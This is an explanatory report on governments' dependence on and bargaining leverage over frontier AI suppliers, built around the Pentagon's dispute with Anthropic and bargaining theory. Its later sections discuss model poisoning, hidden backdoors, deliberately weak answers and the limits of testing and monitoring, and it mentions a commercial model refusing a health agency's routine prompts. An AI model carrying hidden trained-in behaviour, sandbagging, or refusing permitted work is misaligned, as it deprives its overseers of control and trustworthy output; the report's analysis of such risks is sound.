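# Dependence and Leverage Between Governments and Frontier AI Suppliers

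## What a government buys when it buys a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few private developers train these models, and governments pay to use them for paperwork, software, intelligence analysis and military planning. The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships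 with Frontier AI Companies* (2025).

An agreement to buy a frontier model pays for the model itself. To use it, the government also needs chips, servers, software, permits and people, and much of this comes from other companies.

### The layers of supply

Suppose an analyst at a US command opens Maven Smart System, a platform that the military uses in many targeting operations, and asks for a summary of a week's reports about a port. Software from the contractor Palantir finds the relevant documents and sends them, with the question, to a language model. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, stored on servers that a cloud company runs in a data centre approved for secret material. Specialised chips compute the answer, and Palantir's software returns it to the analyst. Officials had to approve the arrangement beforehand, and engineers from several companies had to make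 the parts work together.

Most of the chips come from NVIDIA, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Chips used for classified work must be in a facility approved for classified data, so a developer with ample commercial capacity may have none that a military customer can use for that work.

The cloud host runs the servers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a separate region authorised for data up to the level of Secret, and other regions for more and less sensitive data. An agency cannot yet use a model that its existing host doesn't offer, even if its contract with the developer allows it. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it signed its own classified agreement in late February 2026, because its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

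People use the model through software from an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a working system. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that taxpayers funded the development of Maven Smart System, yet Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and models from several developers work on that data. Such an integrator makes it easier to swap models, since users keep the same screens and data, but it also becomes harder to replace than any of the models.

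Accreditation is official approval for a system to handle information at a given level of sensitivity. The Pentagon grades cloud environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

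An approval covers particular versions of a model on particular services. When Claude was approved for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, Anthropic could offer only Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, both about a year old or more, and only on Amazon's Bedrock service. Approval is also slow. The Pentagon's security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, in early July. It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing.

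A government also buys the help of the supplier's engineers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork from the four 2025 deals that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Many pages are heavily redacted, but they show that developers agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", with company engineers working closely with the department. Few people both hold clearances and know how a particular model fails, and a government that changes supplier loses them along with the model.

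The layers around a model can matter a great deal to its users. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an anonymous official's complaint that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home on a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed the gap on GenAI.mil, which lacked a way for other programs to call the models, tools for building agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), and a link to the inbox. This is one person's impression, and the models also differed. Still, the host, the integrator or the department is responsible for each of these missing features, and a better model would not have supplied any of them.

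### Three forms of delivery

Governments get at a model in one of three ways, and each divides control differently.

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own service, which gives the customer new models soonest but the least control. The developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and the customer sends prompts over a network and gets answers back. The developer can change the model, retire a version, add filters or close an account. Whether it can read the prompts depends on the contract and its own technical choices.

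A developer can also place a copy of the weights in a government or classified cloud. The Pentagon has received Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, this way since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After Anthropic hands the model over, the cloud host and the Pentagon each test it before anyone uses it in operations. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case, Anthropic cannot see the prompts or alter the model after the handover. Its usage restrictions are therefore only contractual promises. AWS, describing its own product, says that in its government regions no operator, whether its own or the developer's, can read prompts, answers or weights while the model runs.

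Anyone may download an open-weight model, and a government can run it on its own machines. Nobody can recall the copy, and the government can retrain it to behave differently. But the government has to find the chips, engineers and security staff itself, and accept any gap between the open models and the best closed ones. Agencies can also rent open-weight models from a host. AWS offers NVIDIA's Nemotron and OpenAI's GPT OSS in its government cloud, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*. Renting means the agency doesn't need its own hardware but does depend on the host, although it could take the same file elsewhere if the relationship broke down.

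| | Developer's own service | Weights in a government or classified cloud | Open weights the government runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the running copy | Developer | Cloud host or government | Government |
| Who can switch it off | Developer | Host or government | Government |
| Who decides when to change version | Developer | Government, from what the developer offers | Government, from what anyone publishes |
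| Who sets its behaviour | Developer | Developer, in training | Developer at first; the government can retrain it |
| Who supplies the successor | Developer | Developer | Any developer that still publishes weights |

Real contracts mix features from these columns. OpenAI's classified agreement provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI also runs its own safety software and keeps cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop", according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*. This gives OpenAI a larger role in daily operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, even though both companies deliver through a cloud.

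The division of control can change when a new model comes out. In June, the security research firm Securosis (2026) complained that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, AWS broke an explicit promise that model developers would never see Bedrock customers' data. Securosis was writing about regulated firms and European organisations, so the episode is not evidence about classified regions, but it does mean that buyers have to check the terms again with each model.

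Outsiders cannot fill in the table at all for most of the Pentagon's current suppliers. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the department had given virtually no details of its newest classified agreements (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

### Why the suppliers are few

Those agreements date from 1 May 2026, when the War Department announced that eight companies would deploy their AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, NVIDIA, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Fewer than eight of these are established suppliers of frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here chiefly as cloud hosts, NVIDIA is above all a chip company, and Reflection is a start-up. At the end of August, users of GenAI.mil could choose between Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The platform had 1.3 million users in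 its first five months.

Few companies try to train frontier models, because training takes enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of money and sought-after researchers. Fewer still supply classified work, because a developer must pay for clearances and accreditation for a year or more before it earns anything from that work. The government's own terms reduce the number further. The Pentagon now insists on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law allows, and Anthropic, whose model was the first on classified military networks, is no longer among its suppliers.

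Toh and Mullins attribute the concentration to older habits. From the 1980s the US government outsourced more and more of its military technology and shed its own capacity to build and maintain systems. Defence firms merged when budgets fell after the Cold War, and competition mostly failed to bring the expected savings. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild some of its own capacity, starting with the data systems that models draw on.

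Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the mistake was to have been "solely reliant on one model", and that the remedy is to have several. Having several would help if a supplier fell behind or withdrew, but it would do little if all three remaining sellers made the same demand, or if a host or integrator they share failed. Signing contracts with several developers also does little to prevent reliance on one, since the Pentagon had agreements with four from July 2025 and, by Michael's account, was still relying on one.

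### How a model differs from a tank or a software licence

An army that buys a tank owns it and can keep it in service for decades. A deployed copy of Claude Gov does not wear out either, because its weights are static, but newer models surpass it within months. The Claude versions approved for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025 were several generations old when Fable 5 appeared a year later. The buyer is therefore mainly interested in future models, which it cannot obtain by stockpiling copies of current ones.

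A software licence is a closer comparison, but a vendor can patch ordinary software one fault at a time. To fix a fault in Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. The new model may be better on average but worse at a task that a particular office cares about, so testing has to start over.

Training also fixes most of how a model behaves, including what it refuses to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A customer with a closed model can write instructions for it,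 but has to ask the developer for help to retrain the weights.

The leading model also changes often, every month or "maybe every week" according to Michael. He added that soldiers using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending a switch he had run himself, so his ranking deserves some skepticism, but he is right that the lead changes often. A government that commits to today's best model will probably have only the second best within a year.

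### Dependence and leverage

Dependence is how much one side would lose if the relationship ended, even after switching to its best alternative. Heavy use alone does not create it. An office that runs every document through Claude depends on Anthropic very little if it could switch to ChatGPT next week and get the same results. But if an office uses Claude for only one task and would need a year of testing and approvals to replace it there, it depends on Anthropic a good deal.

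Leverage is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more if the relationship broke down. A government can therefore depend heavily on a supplier and still have leverage over it, provided the supplier depends on the government even more.

Both kinds of loss appeared when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The government gave itself six months to phase Claude out and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime, which suggests it had no ready replacement. Anthropic gave an appeals court evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its own agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. The rest of the possible losses would come from other customers, whom an ordinary buyer could not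 have scared away.

These positions change over time. Michael said that by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude. The department's dependence on Anthropic must have fallen accordingly. In October, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude date from March.

### The dispute in dates

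In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply-chain-risk designation, which excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was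 still pending on 20 November, when Morse judged that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

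## Working out each side's bargaining position

To judge who has leverage in a dispute between a government and an AI developer, an analyst has to work out what each would be left with if the talks failed. Scholars have studied that problem since the 1940s in work on trading countries, small groups and industrial firms. Their theories are useful here, but each is a poor fit in at least one respect for a government buying AI.

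### Power from the other side's dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that differences in the size and composition of countries' trade could give one country power over another even under free trade, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated that power was. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) recounts that Adam Smith had been more hopeful, expecting free trade to run in so many small channels that a country need not fear losing any one of them.

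A government could compute a similar index from its AI spending, but the result might well be misleading, because a model's price is a poor guide to how hard it would be to replace. The Pentagon's four awards in 2025 had equal ceilings, which did not reflect its reliance on one developer.

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defines power as a property of a relation, not of a person or group alone. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more the more B wants what A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the expense and effort of switching. Dependence usually runs both ways, and two parties that need each other badly can each force painful concessions from the other, even when their power is equal.

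Emerson derives four ways to correct an imbalance. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side provides, or find another source. It can also make the stronger side want more of what it offers, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by joining with others in the same position. A government that depends too heavily on one developer could therefore do some work without frontier models, prepare a second source, become a more valuable customer, or negotiate jointly with its allies. A developer can use the same methods to depend less on a government, for example by earning more from private customers.

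Emerson separates these moves from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side learns to mind a demand less. A developer does this when it rewrites its principles so that it can accept a contract term. It still depends on the state as much as before and is just as exposed to the next demand.

The theory comes from research on small groups, and many of its examples are about children's playmates. It has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate a price. Most of its examples concern benefits that one party can withhold. A state can stop buying from a developer, as any customer can, but it can also use its legal powers to damage the developer's business with everyone else.

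In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) start from the finding that many networks develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can gather information from the traffic that passes through it or cut a rival off. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon and chokepoint effects. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

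The theory is mainly about states that put pressure on foreigners, so it fits a government whose AI developer is under another state's authority better than it fits the Pentagon's dispute with an American company. Even in that dispute, the Pentagon is something of a hub, because many of a developer's other customers also want defence work. The theory also gives analysts a reason to examine cloud hosts and chip makers as well as the developer, since the narrowest chokepoint may lie there.

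### Splitting the gain from a deal

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) is the usual starting point for working out a price. Nash imagined two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences, and set out conditions that the outcome should meet, including the following three. The bargainers never settle for a deal when another would suit both of them better. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the outcome. The only deal that meets all the conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would have without one. If the two sides can pay each other in money, they split the total gain equally.

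In an invented case, a developer's service is worth $100 million to the state over the life of a contract and costs the developer $20 million to provide. If the talks fail, the state goes without the service, the developer spends nothing, and both gain 0. At a price of $60 million, each side gains $40 million (100 − 60 for the state and 60 − 20 for the developer), so the product of their gains, in millions, is 40 × 40 = 1,600. At $50 million, the state gains 50 and the developer 30, and the product is only 1,500. The price is therefore $60 million, which gives the largest product.

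If the state has a second source worth 70 to it, net of the price and the cost of switching, then a deal with the first developer at price *p* gains the state only 100 − *p* − 70, or 30 − *p*. The developer's gain is still *p* − 20. The two gains are equal when *p* is 25, and each side then takes 5 of the 10 that the deal adds over the state's alternative.

Suppose instead that the state has no second source but can inflict a loss of 50 on the developer if talks fail, say by frightening away its other customers. Agreeing spares the developer that loss, so its gain is *p* − 20 + 50, or *p* + 30. The state's gain is 100 − *p*, and the two gains are equal at a price of 35. The threat shifts 25 from the developer to the state without making the service more valuable.

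If the state has both the second source and the threat, the state gains 30 − *p*, the developer gains *p* + 30, and the price is 0. The developer then loses the 20 it spends on the service, but it still prefers that to losing 50.

| What the state has | State's result if talks fail | Developer's result if talks fail | Price | State ends with | Developer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative, no threat | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
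| Second source | 70 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 5 |
| Threat | 0 | −50 | 35 | 65 | 15 |
| Second source and threat | 70 | −50 | 0 | 100 | −20 |

All four prices come from one formula:

price = ½ × (100 + 20 − state's result if talks fail + developer's result if talks fail)

Each extra dollar of loss the state can threaten lowers the price by fifty cents, and so does each dollar of improvement in the state's second source. The developer's own alternatives raise the price at the same rate. If its engineers could earn the company 30 on other work, the price in the first row would rise from 60 to 75.

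Nash's 1950 paper deals only with cases in which neither side can harm the other without the other's consent, so it does not cover the two rows with threats. He added threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where each side first makes a binding threat and the threats set the point from which the two sides split the gain. The prices of 35 and 0 therefore assume that the developer is certain the state would carry out its threat.

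### Whether the state would really leave

There is also a case for 30 rather than 25 as the price with a second source. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses bargainers who take turns making offers and can walk away. In such a model, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the bargainer would get by staying. The state would get 40 by staying and 70 from the second source, so the developer has to cut its price to 30 to match, and has no reason to go lower. A second source worth 35 would not change the price, because the state would never leave for it, whereas under the simple formula the price would fall to 42.5.

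Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two rules in the laboratory and found that their own predicted the deals better than the conventional one. However, Harsanyi and Selten had reached very different conclusions with another model, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein admit is worrying.

For a state that buys AI, the choice of rule probably depends on what the state can do while talks continue. If it has to break off talks and migrate before it can use the second source, 30 is the better estimate of the price. The threat of 50 doesn't lower that price, because the developer still only has to match the 70. If the second model is already running and can take over the work during a stalemate, the state gets 70 while it waits and the figures of 25 and 0 apply, so a second model in daily use strengthens the state's bargaining position more than a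 signed contract for one.

If findings about trade carry over to AI, a government should also gain far more by going from one usable model to two than from five to six. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate that a great power's hold over other countries rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of an input. Modest diversification in a few key sectors would therefore make those countries much more secure.

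The split also depends on patience, and in the alternating-offers model the side that minds delay less gets the larger share. If the developer discounts the future at twice the state's rate, the state takes two-thirds of the gain of 80 and the price drops from 60 to about 47. A developer short of cash would have a weaker bargaining position, and so would a state at war.

### Usage restrictions as a term of the bargain

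The developer and the state also bargain over what the state may do with the model, and the formula can handle usage restrictions much as it handles price. In Nash's model, bargainers who can use money first choose the terms that make the total gain largest, then set a price that divides it. Suppose the state gains 30 from dropping a restriction, and the developer loses 10 through harm to its reputation and staff morale. The total gain rises from 80 to 100, so they drop the restriction. The price rises to 80, and each side gains 50. If the state would gain only 10 and the developer would lose 30, they keep the restriction and the price remains 60.

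A threat should not change which restrictions survive. If the state can threaten the developer with a loss of 50, it ends with 65 by leaving that second restriction in place and taking a lower price, but only 55 by insisting on the restriction's removal. A coercive state that bargained in this way would therefore want a discount rather than the removal of the restriction.

Real disputes don't look much like that, probably because money doesn't settle everything. A procurement official who saves 25 million does not get to keep it, and may care far more about freedom to operate. Some developers regard certain uses as wrong at any price. When neither side will trade the restriction for money, the outcome depends on which side can better withstand a breakdown.

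No contract can list every use of a general-purpose model, so a restriction also determines who decides the cases that nobody foresaw. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) call control over whatever a contract leaves out "residual rights". They point out that when one party buys these rights the other loses them, which always distorts somebody's decisions. They were writing about firms that own assets, so the parallel is loose. Still, an "any lawful use" clause gives the state control over most unlisted cases, while a broadly worded restriction leaves many of them to the developer. Both sides may therefore fight harder over the wording than the uses they now have in mind would justify.

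### When a threat fails

For Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, a threat works only if giving in leaves the target better off than taking the punishment. Suppose the state tells the developer to drop a restriction at the current price of 60, or lose the contract and suffer the loss of 50. Refusing would cost the developer 90, the 40 it earns from the deal plus the 50. If it values the restriction at 100, it refuses. The state then has to offer more, ask for less or carry out the threat.

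The developer may also refuse because it doubts the threat. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the state will back down or a court will block the penalty, the expected penalty is 25 and the expected cost of refusing falls to 65. It will then keep a restriction that it values at 70, which it would have given up if it were certain of the penalty.

Such doubts are reasonable when carrying out the threat would also hurt the state. In the invented case, the state loses its own gain of 40 by breaking off. Binmore and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, hold that the other side can dismiss a threat unless the threatener would still want to carry it out once defied. A state might want to if it is dealing with several developers and thinks the others are watching. A second supplier also makes the threat more believable, because the state would then lose less by breaking off.

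A developer may also refuse because it expects that giving way would bring the same threat next year with a new demand, as Emerson's account of cost reduction would suggest. It then has to weigh one punishment against a series of concessions, which a model of a single negotiation leaves out. Anthropic's refusal to lift its two bans would fit any of these explanations, and outsiders cannot see how much the company valued the bans or how it rated its chances in court.

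### Hold-up and the decision to enter

The developer in the example so far already has a service to sell, but to supply classified work it must first pay for clearances, accreditation and engineering, much of which is of little use to other customers. Such an investment is worth more with the present customer than in its next best use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) calls the difference a quasi-rent. Once the supplier has invested, it would do even worse by leaving, so the customer can demand terms that take most of the quasi-rent, which is known as hold-up. The economist Oliver Williamson developed a related argument in 1979, with more attention to how two parties can manage a long relationship when their contract cannot cover everything that might happen.

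Either the buyer or the supplier can hold up the other. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein 1988) revisits the best-known case, in which General Motors was vulnerable to hold-up by Fisher Body, the supplier of its car bodies, and eventually bought the company. A government that has rebuilt its software and trained its staff around one model also has sunk costs, which the developer could exploit.

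Now the developer in the example must also spend 30 on integration before it can supply anything. If the two could sign a binding contract first, they would divide a gain of 100 − 20 − 30 = 50, and the price would be 75. If they settle the price only after the developer has spent the money, the 30 is gone whether or not they agree, so it drops out of the calculation and the price is 60 again. This is hold-up without any threat, and it costs the developer 15. A developer that expects a price of 60 still enters, because it keeps 10 after all its costs.

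A developer that expects the state to use its threat will plan on a price of 35. That leaves 15 after running costs, so the developer would lose 15 on its investment of 30 and stays out. With no other supplier, the state gets nothing, instead of the 40 it would have had at a price of 60. The ability to threaten would have gained the state 25 in a negotiation with a developer that had already invested. The developer needs a price of at least 50 to break even, and by the formula any threatened loss over 20 pushes the price below that.

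Competition can have a similar effect on the developer, because a price of 25 or 30 would not repay the 30 either. But a state with a second source worth 70 loses nothing when this developer stays away, because the developer's service is worth only 50 after all costs, whereas a state with a threat and no second source drives off a supplier it needed. Competition becomes a problem if the state uses it to push prices so low that no supplier recovers the cost of entry, so a state that wants two suppliers may have to pay both to be ready.

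Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue more generally that targets rearrange their business before a threat arrives, and that a threat to worsen their alternatives disturbs their plans more than an offer of a reward does. In the example, a state that pays the developer 80 to drop a restriction makes entering the market more attractive to others, whereas a state known for threats makes it less attractive.

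Developers have not stopped working with the Pentagon so far. It announced agreements with eight companies about two months after the formal designation of Anthropic. This is evidence against a crude version of the argument, that a single act of coercion drives every developer away. But several of the eight had already made some of the investment needed to enter the market, and a company that doesn't object to the Pentagon's terms has little reason to expect a threat. Developers that would insist on restrictions and have not yet invested are the most likely to stay away, and a list of signatories doesn't show how many of them there are.

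### Why the state's promise is hard to believe

In the example, the state would do best to promise not to use its threat. Before the developer invests, a believable promise is worth 40 to the state, because it brings in a supplier at a price of 60. Once the developer has spent its 30, the state can gain 25 by breaking the promise. The developer can foresee this, so the promise alone may not persuade it to enter.

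A commitment, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein define it, restricts what a party can do later in a way that the party cannot undo. States find it particularly hard to make commitments, because a new minister can reverse an old one's assurance and a legislature can amend a statute. A government also needs to be able to exclude a supplier that an enemy has infiltrated, so it can hardly give up powers such as the supply-chain-risk designation to reassure an honest one. A contract clause protects the developer only as far as a court will enforce it against the state, and the opposite rulings in Anthropic's two lawsuits show how uncertain such enforcement is.

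Klein, Crawford and Alchian stress ownership as the remedy. If one party owns the other, neither has any reason to exploit the other's investment. For frontier AI, the state would have to buy a developer or build its own, then keep the researchers and pay for every new generation of models.

Prepayment is cheaper. If the state pays the integration cost of 30 itself, the developer will enter even when it expects a price of 35, and it will keep 15. The state ends up with 100 − 35 − 30 = 35, which is a little less than the 40 a trusted state would get but far more than nothing.

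Concern for its reputation can also restrain a state. A state that buys from many developers over many years may lose more by scaring off the next one than it gains by squeezing the current one. This restraint works best when the officials who make the threat will still be in office to face the consequences, and political appointees often won't be.

A state that gave up its power to punish would also lose a way to enforce agreements. In later work on coercion between countries, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a powerful state's ability to punish across several relationships at once can make agreements hold where ordinary contracts are hard to enforce. A military that relies on a developer not to withdraw mid-operation has a similar worry about whether the developer will keep its promises. It will give up its threats more readily if it has some other protection against being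 cut off.

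## Checking what a supplier could do to a government that relies on it

A government can't judge how much protection it needs against being cut off until it knows what its supplier can do. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked the Pentagon and Anthropic whether and how Anthropic could affect the way its models work before or after delivering them. By then, American defence agencies had used Claude for about two years, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a security risk. A government should find out what control a supplier has over a model before relying on it.

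Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February, but the four-page Pentagon memorandum justifying it is dated the following Monday. Its author, Emil Michael, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the department's own rules assign such assessments to its under secretary for intelligence. An audit is more credible if the people who carry it out have no part in the negotiation and finish before a dispute begins.

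### Six ways to lose the use of a model

| What goes wrong | Who controls it | How fast it acts | How the government would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier won't renew | Supplier | On the day the contract ends | Renewal talks stall, or the supplier gives notice |
| The contract forbids a use | Supplier, with whoever signed the contract | At once for people who obey the contract | Lawyers read the terms, including those that integrators accepted |
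| The model declines a request | Developer, through training; whoever runs any filters | Within seconds | Users see refusals, but may miss a deliberately weak answer |
| The next model behaves differently | Developer sets the behaviour; whoever holds the running copy sets the date | On the day of the switch | Testers give both models the same tasks |
| The supplier falls behind | Supplier and its rivals | Over months | Testers compare several developers' models regularly |
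| A host or a government cuts the supplier off | Host, or a state with power over the supplier or host | Within hours, at worst | An order, a notice or an outage |

A refusal to renew is the easiest of these to plan for, because the end date is in the contract. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was for two years. The copy on the government's servers would still work after a contract lapsed, but the government would probably lose the right to use it, as well as access to the supplier's engineers and next model. Much would then depend on whether the supplier helped the government switch. During the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered several times to help take Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the department preferred another vendor.

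Contractual bans can be hard to find. Anthropic's restrictions were in a usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted, so an auditor who read only the Pentagon's own contracts might have missed them. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned the two uses at the centre of the dispute.

Such a ban binds people and has no effect on the software. It causes the most trouble when nobody is sure whether it applies. Michael says an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the operation. The D.C. Circuit held in September that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government,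 similarly argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

The California court noted that Michael identified no step Anthropic had taken to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. An officer planning the next operation might still reasonably worry about a supplier's opinions, but that worry would be about a future contract or model, since Anthropic could not have used its usage policy to switch Claude off during the operation.

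A supplier can fall behind its rivals without anyone deciding anything. A government that gives the supplier's model the same test every quarter won't notice, because an unchanged model's score stays level while rival models improve. To see the gap, it has to test the rival models as well.

The customer's own government ordered the fastest cut-off in the California record. Within hours of President Trump's order on 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration said it was suspending every Anthropic model on its USAi platform. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. Anthropic was willing to keep serving all of them. An agency should therefore plan for a cut-off ordered by its own government as well as for a hostile supplier, and a foreign customer also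 has to consider orders from the supplier's home government.

### What Anthropic can do to a running copy of Claude

In the California case, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector gave detailed written declarations about what the company can do after it delivers a model, and the government offered nothing to contradict them. On that evidence, the court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot shut down or alter a deployed copy of Claude or see the prompts, and that the copy cannot degrade on its own.

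The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or change the model's behaviour.

The supplier provided this evidence, and "undisputed" means only that the government did not contest it. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so they were well placed to find a remote switch if one existed. Michael said the department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for intrusions, and the government's lawyers never claimed the audit had found any.

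The same may not be true of another government's supplier. The government's engineers can check who holds the administrator accounts, whether the servers have any network connection to the developer, whether the software needs a licence key that expires, and who must approve the installation of a new version. The answers may differ between contracts. OpenAI, for example, has a larger role in the daily running of its classified models than Anthropic had.

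### How the Pentagon's argument changed

In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company felt that its "redlines" had been crossed. Michael also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The memorandum did not explain how Anthropic could reach a deployed copy.

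In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They described the threat as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train unwanted behaviour into a new model before delivering it.

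According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the July hearing, Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the government had changed its argument only after learning that Anthropic had no control over deployed models. The court later treated the change as evidence that the government's stated reasons were a pretext. This is a good reason to doubt the Pentagon's motives in March, but the later argument could still be right.

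The government's lawyer made that argument at the same hearing. An army can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification, but nobody can do this with a frontier model. The Pentagon also needs new models regularly, and each one might contain an undisclosed guardrail. Judge Rita Lin asked whether a shipment of drones could also contain a hidden component that made them self-destruct. The lawyer replied that the models are far larger and more opaque than hardware or ordinary software.

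If he is right, the risk applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining complaint about Anthropic was that it had lost trust in the company. But trust is a poor way to decide which suppliers to check, because, as Anthropic's lawyer remarked, a real saboteur would promise the customer anything and then carry out the sabotage. A government that takes model poisoning seriously should check OpenAI, Google and xAI as carefully as Anthropic, even when it is on good terms with them.

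### What testing can rule out

The cloud host and the Pentagon test new Claude models with prompts that imitate real work, and compare the answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests. Because a deployed copy of a model does not change, the results remain valid for that copy as long as the software around it stays the same. If the integrator changes the instructions, documents or tools it gives the model, the testers have to repeat the tests.

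Tests like these are good at finding common faults. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a fraction *p* of prompts. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 3,000 tests and a *p* of one in 1,000, that chance is about 5%. If a model passes all 3,000, testers can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that sort. On a system that handles a million prompts a day, that could still mean hundreds of bad answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million passes without a failure.

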